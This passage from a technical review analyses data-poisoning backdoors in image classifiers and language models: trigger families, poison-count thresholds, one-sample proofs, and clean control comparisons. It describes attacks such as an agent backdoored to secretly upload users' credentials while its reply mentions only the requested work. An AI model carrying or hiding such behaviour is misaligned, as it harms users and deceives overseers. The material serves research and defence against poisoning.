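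Lelle's training data also lacked decoys like Khilar's, which would have penalised a model that responded to "RFC" alone, so nothing in the data trained the models to be more specific. An attacker can control how precise a trigger is by adding decoys or leaving them out.

### Designing a family of triggers

The classifier's response to other RFCs was a side effect of the training. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) set out to produce such a response in image classifiers. Their attacker poisons the training data with one trigger, called the anchor, and later uses a family of related triggers that were not in that data. A defender who found and blocked the anchor would not have blocked the related triggers. The attacker can't see the victim's model, so they design the attack on a substitute model.

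The method relies on how a classifier represents images internally. Each image becomes a point in a space with many dimensions, and the classifier gives each class a score at that point. The attacker chooses an anchor whose images form a tight cluster deep inside the target class's region. A new trigger should work if its images land close enough to that cluster:

$$2 L \rho < \gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is the target class's lead over the next best class at the centre of the cluster, $\rho$ is the furthest the new trigger's images may be from that centre, and $L$ is the most any score can change per unit of distance. Over a distance $\rho$, the target's score can fall and a rival's can rise by at most $L\rho$ each, so the lead shrinks by at most $2L\rho$. If the lead is 6 and $L$ is 1, any image less than 3 from the centre still gets the target label. Feng and colleagues don't estimate $L$ for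 real networks, so the condition explains the design but doesn't guarantee that a particular trigger will work.

They tested the attack on five datasets and five types of network. With 0.5% of the training images poisoned, the family averaged an attack success rate of at least 90% in all 25 combinations.

A more detailed test on CIFAR-10 shows where the generalisation stops. The anchor worked 99.5% of the time, and the family, which consists of limited changes to the anchor along chosen directions, worked 97.1% of the time. Random changes along those directions worked 75% of the time with no check on where the images landed, and 93.5% of the time when they passed such a check. Changes along other directions worked 10.1% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

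The poisoned model therefore doesn't accept just any pattern as a trigger. "Unseen" also has a limited meaning here, because every member of the family is a variation on the anchor. The 10.1% figure comes from a poisoned model, so it doesn't rule out some effect on a clean one. Feng and colleagues use a substitute model to select triggers that lead towards the target class, and the searches by Tao and colleagues showed that triggers found on one clean network often transfer to another. Testing the same family on a clean classifier would show whether it has an effect there too.

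### Alternative triggers and the missing clean search

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, make a broader claim. They argue that backdoor training inevitably creates many alternative triggers, which can look nothing like the original. Their method starts by measuring how the original trigger shifts a network's internal features:

$$d = \frac{\mu^{\text{trig}} - \mu^{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu^{\text{trig}} - \mu^{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

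$\mu^{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu^{\text{clean}}$ are the average features of images with and without the trigger, so $d$ is the direction in which the trigger pushes them. A program then makes faint changes to an image in order to increase

$$J(x) = -\text{CE}\big(f(x), y_t\big) + \beta\, \langle \varphi(x), d \rangle$$

The first term rises as the model becomes more confident in the target class $y_t$. The second, weighted by $\beta$, rises as the image's features $\varphi(x)$ move along $d$.

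On CIFAR-10, these changes worked between 92% and 100% of the time, depending on the network and the original attack. One defence reduced the original triggers' success rates to between 8% and 21%, but the researchers could still find alternative triggers in the repaired models that worked 74% to 87% of the time.

It is less certain that these successes involve the backdoor. The program makes a separate change for each image, and an ordinary attack of this kind can also fool a clean model. When Abad and colleagues dropped the second term and aimed only for the target class, they still succeeded 98.18% of the time on one poisoned model, with a quarter of the maximum change per pixel. They accept that a high success rate alone doesn't prove an attack uses the backdoor, which is why they added the second term.

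But the second term doesn't solve the problem. In their explanation of the mechanism, Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region as all the features that the classifier assigns to the target class, including those of genuine members. They also found that $d$ mainly raises the target class's score, so almost any successful push towards that class would probably move some way along $d$.

They tried the original triggers on clean models, found that they worked about as often as chance, and concluded that clean models have no such region. That test doesn't show what a search would find. Tao and colleagues found single patches that worked on most images in clean CIFAR-10 models, and finding a separate change for each image is easier. Without the same search on clean models, the results after repair could mean either that the backdoor survived or that the repaired models were as fragile as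 any others.

The patches that Sun and colleagues took from altered images worked far more often on poisoned models than on clean ones, so they are better evidence that poisoning creates additional triggers. Lelle's results are convincing for the same reason.

### Whether such data counts as poisoned

One objection to all the cases described here is that somebody chose each dataset to install a behaviour, and any sample an attacker adds for that purpose is poisoned. On this view, every benevolent goal in the Terminator data is a poisoned sample, even though none of them mentions 1984.

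The usual reply is that an inspector can't identify any single sample as the poisoned one. The Hitler dataset is the best example. Many people like Wagner, and deleting that detail would leave 89 others. The combination of details is what identifies Hitler. If each detail were true of one person in five and the details were independent, two would fit one person in 25, and twelve about one in 244 million.

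The reply is much weaker for some of the other datasets. A quality classifier flagged all of Bouaziz and colleagues' crafted passages. Tan and colleagues' samples contain unsafe requests. Kong and colleagues' samples passed a filter for harmful content, but they all share a trigger and a fixed opening, which a search for repeated phrases might find. The reply is strongest for the data from Betley and colleagues, who expect filters to struggle with it but haven't tested any.

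The objection is right about what the attacker did, but the reply is about what a defender can see. A defender could see the same data even if nobody had bad intentions. A naturalist could compile the same 208 old bird names for an honest purpose, and a model trained on them would presumably shift in the same way, although none of the samples would be poisoned. If an honest dataset happened to create a trigger like 1984, it would be a natural trigger, and an inspector who read every sample could not tell it from a planted one.

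## The view that poisoning needs a minimum number of samples

Several experiments suggest that a handful of poisoned training samples has almost no effect, and that a backdoor appears only once their number passes a threshold. The thresholds range from a single sample to around a thousand, depending on the trigger, the payload and the training method. Each one applies to a trigger that the attacker chose in advance, so these results don't show that a model trained without poisoned samples has no backdoor.

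### Training 72 models from scratch

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which uses computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of model and dataset with all three poison counts and three random seeds.

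Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers chose this gibberish payload partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other payloads only become measurable after fine-tuning.

They measured it by perplexity, which is high when the tokens of a text are hard to predict:

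$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_T$ are the tokens, and $P$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50.

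With 100 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded. With 250 it succeeded at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 200. Anthropic, the AI company that carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also published charts of how the backdoor developed. These are approximate readings for the models trained with 250 poisoned documents and the standard amount of text:

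| Parameters | Share of training completed when the backdoor appeared | Poisoned documents seen by then | Later increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 75% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 45% | 110 | 410–520 |
| 7 and 13 billion | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |

The number of poisoned documents needed is only roughly constant across model sizes, since the smallest model needed the most documents and ended up with the weakest effect. With 500 documents, the results were much more similar across the four sizes, and the backdoor began to appear after 100 to 125 documents in all of them. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have stopped just short of the threshold. Souly and colleagues tested no count between 100 and 250, so they couldn't locate the threshold more precisely.

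The charts for the 600-million-parameter models also show that the trigger led to high-perplexity text at the very start of training, when the models had seen hardly any poisoned documents. The effect mostly faded within the first 50 to 100 poisoned documents, long before the backdoor appeared. It was probably the response of a barely trained model to an unfamiliar string, but a tester who looked only at that moment might have mistaken it for a backdoor.

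### Count versus share

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. This is 0.0035% of the training text of the smallest model and 0.00016% of that of the largest. If the share decided whether the attack worked, an attacker would have to keep it at 0.0035% by adding more documents as the dataset grew:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% |
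|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

250 documents were enough in every row. Earlier work had assumed that attackers would need many more. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the attacker controls 0.1% of the pretraining data, which for the largest model here would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

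The comparison between model sizes doesn't fully separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data, because the larger models had more parameters as well as more text. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could offset the poisoned documents' smaller share. The runs with half and twice the usual text are a better test because they keep model size fixed. The backdoor also appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in these runs, but they cover only a fourfold range of data, compared with more than twentyfold between the smallest and largest models.

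### Switching from English to German

Souly and colleagues tested another payload on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints, copies of the model saved throughout its training. The trigger was a phrase of three Latin-looking words, and the payload was to continue an English text in German. To make a poisoned sample, the researchers inserted the phrase at a random point in a text and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. They then resumed pretraining from a checkpoint saved about halfway through the original run.

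The researchers varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, even though those trained with a lower share had seen far more clean text. The researchers also took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through pretraining, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned samples. All three models reached a high attack success rate after four batches, so the extra clean text seen by the later checkpoints gave no protection.

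The model needed more poisoned samples when they made up a larger part of each batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to make a certain number of updates on batches that contain poison, however many poisoned samples each batch holds. Suppose it needs 20 such updates and each batch contains 1,024 samples. It would train on about 2,000 poisoned samples if 10% of each batch were poison, and about 10,000 if half were.

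This gradient-step hypothesis can't be the whole explanation. Models trained on denser batches needed slightly fewer updates, and four updates were enough when the batches contained only poison, so the amount of poison in each update also seems to matter. The distinction probably doesn't matter for an attacker who scatters documents across the web, because two of the documents would rarely land in the same batch.

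### Fine-tuning on a few dozen poisoned samples

Fine-tuning required even fewer samples. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The training data contained ordinary instructions, harmful requests answered with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests followed by the trigger and a harmful answer. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. But they matched every poisoned sample with a refusal, so adding poisoned samples also gave the model more examples of when not to comply.

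They fitted a formula to the results, in which $k$ is the poison count and $n$ the total number of training samples:

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

As $k$ increases, the exponent approaches zero and the success rate approaches 86%. For two sizes of dataset, the formula gives:

| Poison count | 1,000 samples in total | 100,000 samples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.0009% |
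| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

A hundred times as much data makes a clear difference at 10 poisoned samples and almost none at 50. The success rate also rises gradually with the number of poisoned samples, so any threshold on this curve depends on the success rate one requires.

The formula is only a rough guide. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well and that small changes to the data can produce a different formula. The model they poisoned with 100 samples for a separate check answered 96% of triggered harmful requests, above the formula's maximum.

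The researchers found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It needed more samples than Llama before it would comply with harmful requests. With the German payload, it passed a success rate of 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples in total. (The formula they published for these runs puts the 80% mark at 32 to 37 samples, perhaps because they rounded its constants.)

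The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. In runs with 0 to 180 poisoned samples out of 1,000, the number needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20 as the researchers raised the learning rate sixteenfold. The developer chooses the learning rate, so an attacker may not know the threshold in advance.

The order of the samples can also matter. In one comparison on Llama, 20 poisoned samples had a lasting effect if they came at the beginning of fine-tuning but not if they came at the end. This is surprising, since one would expect later training to weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that the ordinary instructions made the payload harder to learn, but they have no good explanation.

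### An agent that needed 750 samples

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a much higher threshold for a backdoor in an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The trigger is a date in 2026 in the agent's instructions. When the trigger is present, the agent runs the requested command and a second one that uploads the user's credentials, but its reply mentions only the requested work. A model fine-tuned on only the benign conversations never uploaded the credentials.

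To find out how much poisoned data this took, they fine-tuned Qwen3 4B in 161 runs, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations met this standard, and success became common from about 1,000.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned conversations matters and their share of the data does not. One of their arguments is that success didn't rise steadily with the share. The attack succeeded in 22 of 48 runs when poison made up 25% to 35% of the data, but in only 6 of 17 when it made up 35% to 45%. This difference could easily be chance, and success was much more common at the highest shares than at the lowest. Runs with a high share also usually had more poisoned conversations, so grouping the runs by share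 can't separate the two effects. Their better evidence is that the attack failed with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, however much benign data was used, even where poison made up nearly half the data.

The random seed often decided the outcome near the threshold. Four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign conversations had success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses differed by less than 0.007, so a developer watching the loss could not have told them apart. Pallakonda and colleagues don't estimate the chance of success for each combination, because four runs are too few. If two of four succeed, the true probability could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

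The benign conversations kept the payload tied to its trigger. When there were at least as many benign conversations as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor made the upload on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When there were fewer benign than poisoned conversations, only 7 of 27 models were this selective. With 795 benign conversations, the typical model made the upload on 94% of untriggered requests, which is an unconditional shift rather than a backdoor. The balance between poisoned and clean data therefore matters, because a model can learn a payload without learning when to withhold it.

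### Why the thresholds differ

The stage of training is unlikely to explain the gap between 250 documents and 750 conversations. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, and Souly and colleagues found that poisoning took fewer samples in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

The difference in triggers is a more plausible reason. The word in angle brackets is a rare string that comes directly before the gibberish. The agent's trigger is the year in its instructions, and the benign conversations have years such as 2024 and 2025 in the same place. Like the decoys in the capital-city example, these penalise a model that responds to any date. Lelle's prompt classifier, which had no decoys, needed only 25 poisoned samples.

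The payloads also differ in how exact they must be. Almost any string of random tokens counts as gibberish, while the agent has to write one particular upload command. The standards of success differ too. A rise of 50 in perplexity is a fairly low threshold, and the runs with 250 documents easily exceeded it. The agent that made the upload on 88.6% of triggered requests counts as a failure, but would have passed the 80% threshold used for GPT-3.5. The agent that did so on 23.1% would have failed by either standard, so the definition of success accounts for only part of the difference.

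The gradient-step hypothesis predicts that densely packed poison is less efficient, and the agent's data was dense. But it also implies that adding benign conversations should help the attacker by spreading the same poison over more updates. With 750 poisoned conversations, batches of 32 and two passes through the data, training takes about 97 updates with the fewest benign conversations and about 246 with the most. The minimum stayed at 750 across this range. Nobody has changed the trigger, payload and batch size one at a time to measure how much each contributes.

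A well-designed trigger can also make the threshold far lower. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a faint pattern that would stand out as much as possible from the normal variation in photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so the pattern they calculated was a checkerboard, in which every pixel differs from its neighbours. They added it to 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and kept the correct labels. The attack success rate was as high as 95.72%. On a larger image dataset, they poisoned 520 images, or 0.4%, and the attack succeeded over 83% of the time.

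### A single poisoned sample

According to the one-poison hypothesis, a single sample can be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved this under certain conditions. Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and answers 1 if the total is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Training chooses the weights $f$ that minimise

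$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert f \rVert^2 + C \sum_{(x,y)} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y\, f^\top x\big)$$

The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalises every sample $x$ whose score $f^\top x$ isn't at least 1 away from zero on the side that matches its label $y$, which is 1 or −1. The constant $C$ sets how much these penalties count.

The attacker doesn't need to see any of the clean data. They do need to know the learning algorithm, $C$, the number of clean samples $n$, the greatest length $R$ of any clean sample, and a limit $B$ on the size of the scores. They pick a random direction and add one sample $x_p$ of length $r$ in that direction, with the label 1. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given sample. The cosine of the angle between $x_p$ and each clean sample is therefore very likely to be smaller in size than some small number $\tau$.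 The theorem states that if

$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

then, with high probability, adding $B x_p$ to any clean input makes the classifier answer 1.

To see why, suppose that training ended with the poisoned sample's score below 1, so that the sample was still penalised. At the minimum, $f$ is a weighted sum of the samples, in which a penalised sample has the full weight $C$ and no other sample has more. The poisoned sample's score would then be at least $C(r^2 - n\tau R r)$, where $r^2$ comes from the sample itself and $n\tau R r$ is the most that the clean samples can subtract. The condition on $r$ makes this total greater than 1, which contradicts the assumption, so the score must be at least 1. Adding $B$ times the poisoned sample to an input therefore raises the input's score by at least $B$, enough to bring even the lowest possible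 score, $-B$, up to zero.

For example, let the clean data be (1, 0) with label 1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, and let $C$ be 1. The second value could be a pixel that is black in every image. Training on the clean data gives the weights (1, 0). The attacker then adds the sample (0, 2) with label 1 to the training data. Training now sets the second weight, $f_2$, to minimise $\frac{1}{2}f_2^2 + \max(0,\, 1 - 2f_2)$, which is lowest at $f_2 = 0.5$. The new weights are (1, 0.5), and both clean samples keep their old scores. But if the attacker adds (0, 2) to the sample (−1, 0), its score rises from −1 to −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, and the classifier labels it 1.

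Another million clean samples whose second entry is zero would leave $f_2$ unchanged, so the trigger would still work even though the poison made up only a millionth of the data. This depends on the training program summing the penalties. If it averaged them, the length required in this example would grow with the square root of the number of samples.

The example is easy for the attacker because the clean data never uses the second value, so any $r$ above $1/\sqrt{C}$ is enough. Otherwise the poisoned sample may have to be extreme. With 1,000 clean samples of length at most 1, $\tau = 0.1$ and $C = 1$, its length must exceed 100. An outlier check would easily find such a sample, and Peinemann and colleagues do not claim that their attack is hard to detect.

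In practice they needed less than the theorem requires. They tested linear models and ReLU networks on seven datasets, and in the classification tasks one poisoned sample made the trigger work on every test input. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean image. But the trigger was about four times that length, so it might well fail Tao and colleagues' condition that a person should still recognise the original image.

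For networks with several layers, the proof requires very wide layers, no constant terms and weights that stay close to their random starting values. Without constant terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so a large enough multiple of the poisoned sample outweighs everything else in the input.

The theorems don't cover language models, and a text attacker can't make a word a hundred times larger. But Anthropic points out that an attacker who was certain to get one web page into the training data could make that page longer. The figure of 250 documents is therefore partly a result of how the researchers divided up the poison. They didn't test whether one long page would work as well as 250 short ones.

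### Larger models and further training

It remains uncertain whether 250 documents would also be enough for pretrained models with more than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that more complex payloads, such as faulty code, may follow a different pattern. A 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues cite, concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. If so, larger models might need fewer documents. The experiments on agents have the opposite implication for complex payloads, but they involve a single small model.

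A backdoor planted in pretraining also has to survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so thresholds measured right after poisoning may be too low. When Souly and colleagues continued to train Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 updates, the German backdoor slowly weakened. Every version started with a success rate near 100%, but how fast the rate fell depended on how they had arranged the poison. When they fine-tuned Llama on all the poison first and then on 100,000 clean samples, the success rate fell almost to zero regardless of how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

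They also simulated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. With 100 or more such samples, the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 fell below 30%, and longer training brought it close to zero in Pythia. This test favors the defender because the samples directly oppose the payload, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would be unlikely to think of training a model this way.

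Other studies that Souly and colleagues cite have mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived later training, while backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but they planted the backdoors after pretraining. Souly and colleagues regard the question as open.

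### From 100 samples to none

Since 100 poisoned documents failed, it seems to follow that none would do nothing. To see how far this holds, let $f_k$ be a model trained with $k$ poisoned samples, $t_0$ the trigger in those samples and $c$ the success rate that counts as a working backdoor. The threshold is

$$k^* = \min\{k : \text{ASR}(f_k, t_0) \ge c\}$$

If $k^*$ is greater than zero, then $\text{ASR}(f_0, t_0) < c$, meaning that the attacker's chosen trigger doesn't work well enough on the clean model. This is a reasonable inference for the word in angle brackets, even though none of the 72 models had a poison count of zero. A model that still writes normal text after being trained on the trigger followed by gibberish 100 times would be unlikely to write gibberish if it had never been trained on the pair.

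Poisoning that falls short of the threshold can still have an effect. An agent that uploads a user's credentials on 23% of triggered requests fails the 90% standard but is still dangerous. A model can also learn something about a payload before ever producing it, as Bouaziz and colleagues showed when they found the tokens of a secret response among a model's top predictions.

More importantly, the inference covers only $t_0$ and doesn't limit how well a trigger found by searching the clean model might work. The patch that fooled the VGG16 network worked without any poisoned samples, and no experiment on the number of poisoned samples could have predicted it or ruled it out. Souly and colleagues tested the triggers they had planted and didn't search their models for others.

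Inductive backdoors also limit the inference, because their poisoned samples never contain the trigger. Betley and colleagues used no samples that mentioned 1984, so a threshold for the number of triggered samples doesn't apply to their attack. GPT-4.1 may well have to learn a minimum number of benevolent goals before the year 1984 turns it malevolent, but that would be a threshold for samples without the trigger.

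## How clean control models show whether poisoning caused the behaviour

A trigger that works on a poisoned model might have worked without the poison. To find out, researchers can give the same triggered inputs to a clean control model, trained in the same way without the poison. The effect of the poison is the difference between the two attack success rates:

$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(f_k, t) - \text{ASR}(f_0, t)$$

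Here $f_k$ is the model trained with $k$ poisoned samples, $f_0$ is the clean control and $t$ is the trigger.

The phrase "Respond Spanish:" shows why the subtraction matters. The example comes from a study of backdoored language models that Hughes, Xing and colleagues posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum. An ordinary model answers in Spanish when an English prompt begins with the phrase and in English when it doesn't, so the phrase would have an ASR close to 100%. If an attacker added poisoned samples to teach a model this behaviour, the ASR would hardly change, and $\Delta$ would be about zero.

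### What each comparison rules out

Researchers also compare the triggered poisoned model with other things, and each comparison rules out a different explanation. In the capital-city example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes the model endorse the user's suggestion, and the comparisons would be:

| Comparison | Capital-city example | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model without the trigger | The same questions without the phrase | The model agrees with every suggestion |
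| Poisoned model with a similar but wrong trigger | The same questions after "Quartz folder:" | Any similar prefix has the same effect |
| Untouched base model with the trigger | The model before any fine-tuning | The model already behaved this way |
| Clean fine-tune with the trigger | A model fine-tuned on honest answers only | Ordinary fine-tuning caused the behaviour |
| Model trained on the trigger with normal answers | A model that saw "Quartz ledger:" followed by honest answers | Seeing the phrase in training was enough |

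The clean control can't replace the comparison without the trigger, because $\Delta$ includes any change that affects every input. In Kong and colleagues' test of *BadNets* on Llama 3, for example, poisoning raised the rate of harmful answers by around 70 points, but only 5 of them depended on the trigger. To isolate that part, a tester can measure what the trigger adds in each model and subtract one from the other:

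$$\Delta_{\text{trigger}} = \big[\text{ASR}(f_k, t) - \text{ASR}(f_k, \varnothing)\big] - \big[\text{ASR}(f_0, t) - \text{ASR}(f_0, \varnothing)\big]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the same inputs without the trigger.

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to actions, so that a controller can learn inside it. *When the World Lies* (2026) reports the controller's return, or total reward, with and without the trigger for both a poisoned world model and a clean control. With the poisoned model, the trigger cut the return from 952.1 to 16.9, a drop of 935.2 points. With the clean control, the return fell from 957.1 to 955.2, a drop of 1.9. Only the poison can explain the 933.3-point difference between the two drops.

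The researchers also tried to repair the poisoned model by training it further on clean data, and they gave the clean control the same training. When they raised the learning rate thirtyfold, the trigger no longer reduced the poisoned model's return, which was 647.8 without the trigger and 669.5 with it. The backdoor seemed to be gone, though the model had lost about a third of its performance. The same training cut the clean control's return to 155.7, so it can ruin a model that was never poisoned. With less clean data, both models' returns ended up at around 50, where the controller already fails and a trigger can do little further harm. The poisoned model did much better than the control after the full repair, which is odd and may reflect large differences between individual runs.

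If a poisoned model rarely shows the behaviour without the trigger, that is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the trigger, but a higher rate is harder to interpret. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in hidden words, in any order. One poisoned model complied with 89% of harmful prompts when the trigger was present and 18% when it was absent. The paper attributes the 18% to the model's own tendency to comply, not to the backdoor. That may well be right, but the poison could also have weakened the model's refusals in general, and the two figures alone can't rule that out. The paper's explanation would be much more convincing if a clean control also complied with about 18% of the prompts.

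### Similar but wrong triggers

Near-trigger accuracy (NTA) measures how precisely a backdoor responds to its own trigger. Souly and colleagues report it alongside attack success rate and clean accuracy for a Llama model that they fine-tuned on 100 poisoned samples out of 1,000. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger, none without it and 7% with a similar phrase, so its clean accuracy was 100% and its NTA was 93%. In their experiments on Pythia, poisoning also lowered NTA somewhat while clean accuracy stayed the same. Further training on clean text quickly brought NTA back to nearly 100%, but the attack success rate fell only slowly. This makes the backdoor more precise and harder to find by accident, so an attacker may prefer to poison the data early.

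Hu and colleagues tested their command-line agent with a different kind of wrong trigger. The real trigger was a rare string of characters hidden inside a short block of context, such as a log or a chat message. For the wrong trigger, they kept the block but replaced the string with a neutral identifier. The poisoned models produced the payload in at most 0.06% of attempts on prompts without the real trigger, including these, so the text around the trigger can't explain the attack.

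Hughes and colleagues trained models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters to stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger such as "pls" appeared. They then tested about 12,000 random tokens from each model's vocabulary, along with a list of likely triggers. The planted trigger usually worked well, but so did many of the other tokens. In Qwen3 4B, the planted trigger ranked around the middle. Hughes and colleagues conclude that poisoning had made the models easy to manipulate in general. This conclusion depends on a clean control because an unpoisoned model might also give in to many of these tokens, so they included a clean model in the comparison.

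### Base models and clean fine-tunes

The untouched base model is the easiest control to obtain, since the researchers already have it. Souly and colleagues used this control to choose their test questions, discarding harmful questions that the original Llama model didn't refuse. Any later compliance therefore had to result from fine-tuning, but not necessarily from the poison, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also change a model.

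Their tests of general ability show how large that change can be. They compared the original model with one fine-tuned on 1,000 samples without poison and one fine-tuned on 1,000 samples including 100 poisoned ones:

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy, correct answers | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge, correct answers | 84% | 41% | 54% |
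| PIQA, correct answers | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, refusals of harmless questions | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The poisoned model scored 20 points lower on ARC Easy than the original model, but the model fine-tuned on clean data lost 45 points, so the drop alone doesn't show that the poison did harm. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the loss to a change of format, because the fine-tuned models had trouble answering with the letter of a multiple-choice option. They suspect that the poisoned model did better than the clean one because its training data was more varied.

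The greater variety also means the two fine-tunes may have differed in more than the poison. The usual recipe matched every poisoned sample with a refusal, so removing the poison would also remove the refusals. A better control would remove the poisoned samples but keep the refusals.

These figures concern general ability, but measuring the poison's effect on the payload requires the clean model's ASR. Souly and colleagues did train GPT-3.5 with no poisoned samples in one set of runs with the German payload. Hu and colleagues' clean agents never produced the payload on triggered prompts, so nearly all of the poisoned agents' success counts towards $\Delta$.

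In the capital-city experiments, the clean rate could be much higher. Khilar reports that clean versions of one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, answered only 57% of untriggered questions correctly. Some of the wrong answers may have repeated the user's wrong suggestion, which is also the payload. If all of them did, and "Quartz ledger:" had no effect on the clean model, its ASR would be about 43%. An ASR of 100% after poisoning could then be an increase of only 57 points. By contrast, the payload of Hu and colleagues was a command containing the attacker's web address, which a clean model would be very unlikely to produce. Controls therefore matter most when the payload is something models sometimes do anyway, such as agreeing with a user, complying with a request or choosing a wrong label.

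Another difference is that the poisoned model has seen the trigger in training and the clean fine-tune hasn't. A clean model might react to a strange string because it is unfamiliar, and a poisoned model might respond to a string because it stood out in training. A model trained on the trigger with normal answers would separate these effects from the link between trigger and payload. Khilar's decoys, which are similar prefixes paired with honest answers, come close to this. If the payload stays off after a decoy, seeing a special prefix in training isn't enough to produce it. But the same model is trained on both the decoys and the real trigger, and their wording differs, so decoys don't fully replace a separate control.

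### When researchers leave out the clean success rate

To test a backdoor detector, *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains ten clean and ten poisoned language-model classifiers for each setting. It reports accuracy for the clean models but marks their attack success rate (ASR) as "not applicable". Yet a clean classifier also has an ASR, since it will assign some triggered inputs to the attacker's target class by mistake.

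The size of this share depends on the number of classes and on which inputs count. If the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes and the trigger has no effect on the clean model, the expected rate for inputs from the other classes is

$$\text{ASR}(f_0, t) \approx \frac{1 - a}{K - 1}$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $K$ is the number of classes. The paper gives no formula for ASR, so it's worth calculating a second figure in case the researchers also counted inputs that already belonged to the target class. With equally common classes, that figure is about $1/K$. These are the estimates for Flan-T5-small, the smallest of the four models:

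| Task | Classes | Clean accuracy | Clean ASR, inputs from other classes | Clean ASR, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 90.84% | 9.2% | 50% |
| Questions by topic | 7 | 79.76% | 3.4% | 14% |

The topic classifier is less accurate than the film-review classifier, but its expected attack success rate (ASR) is lower because its errors are divided among six wrong topics. When the film-review classifier mislabels a negative review, the error always goes to "positive", the target class.

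Poisoned models had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 88% to 100% on film reviews. If the ASR counted only negative reviews, the poison added roughly 78 to 91 percentage points, so the missing clean control makes little difference. If it counted all reviews, the poison added about 38 to 50 points, a much weaker effect than one would infer from the published rates.

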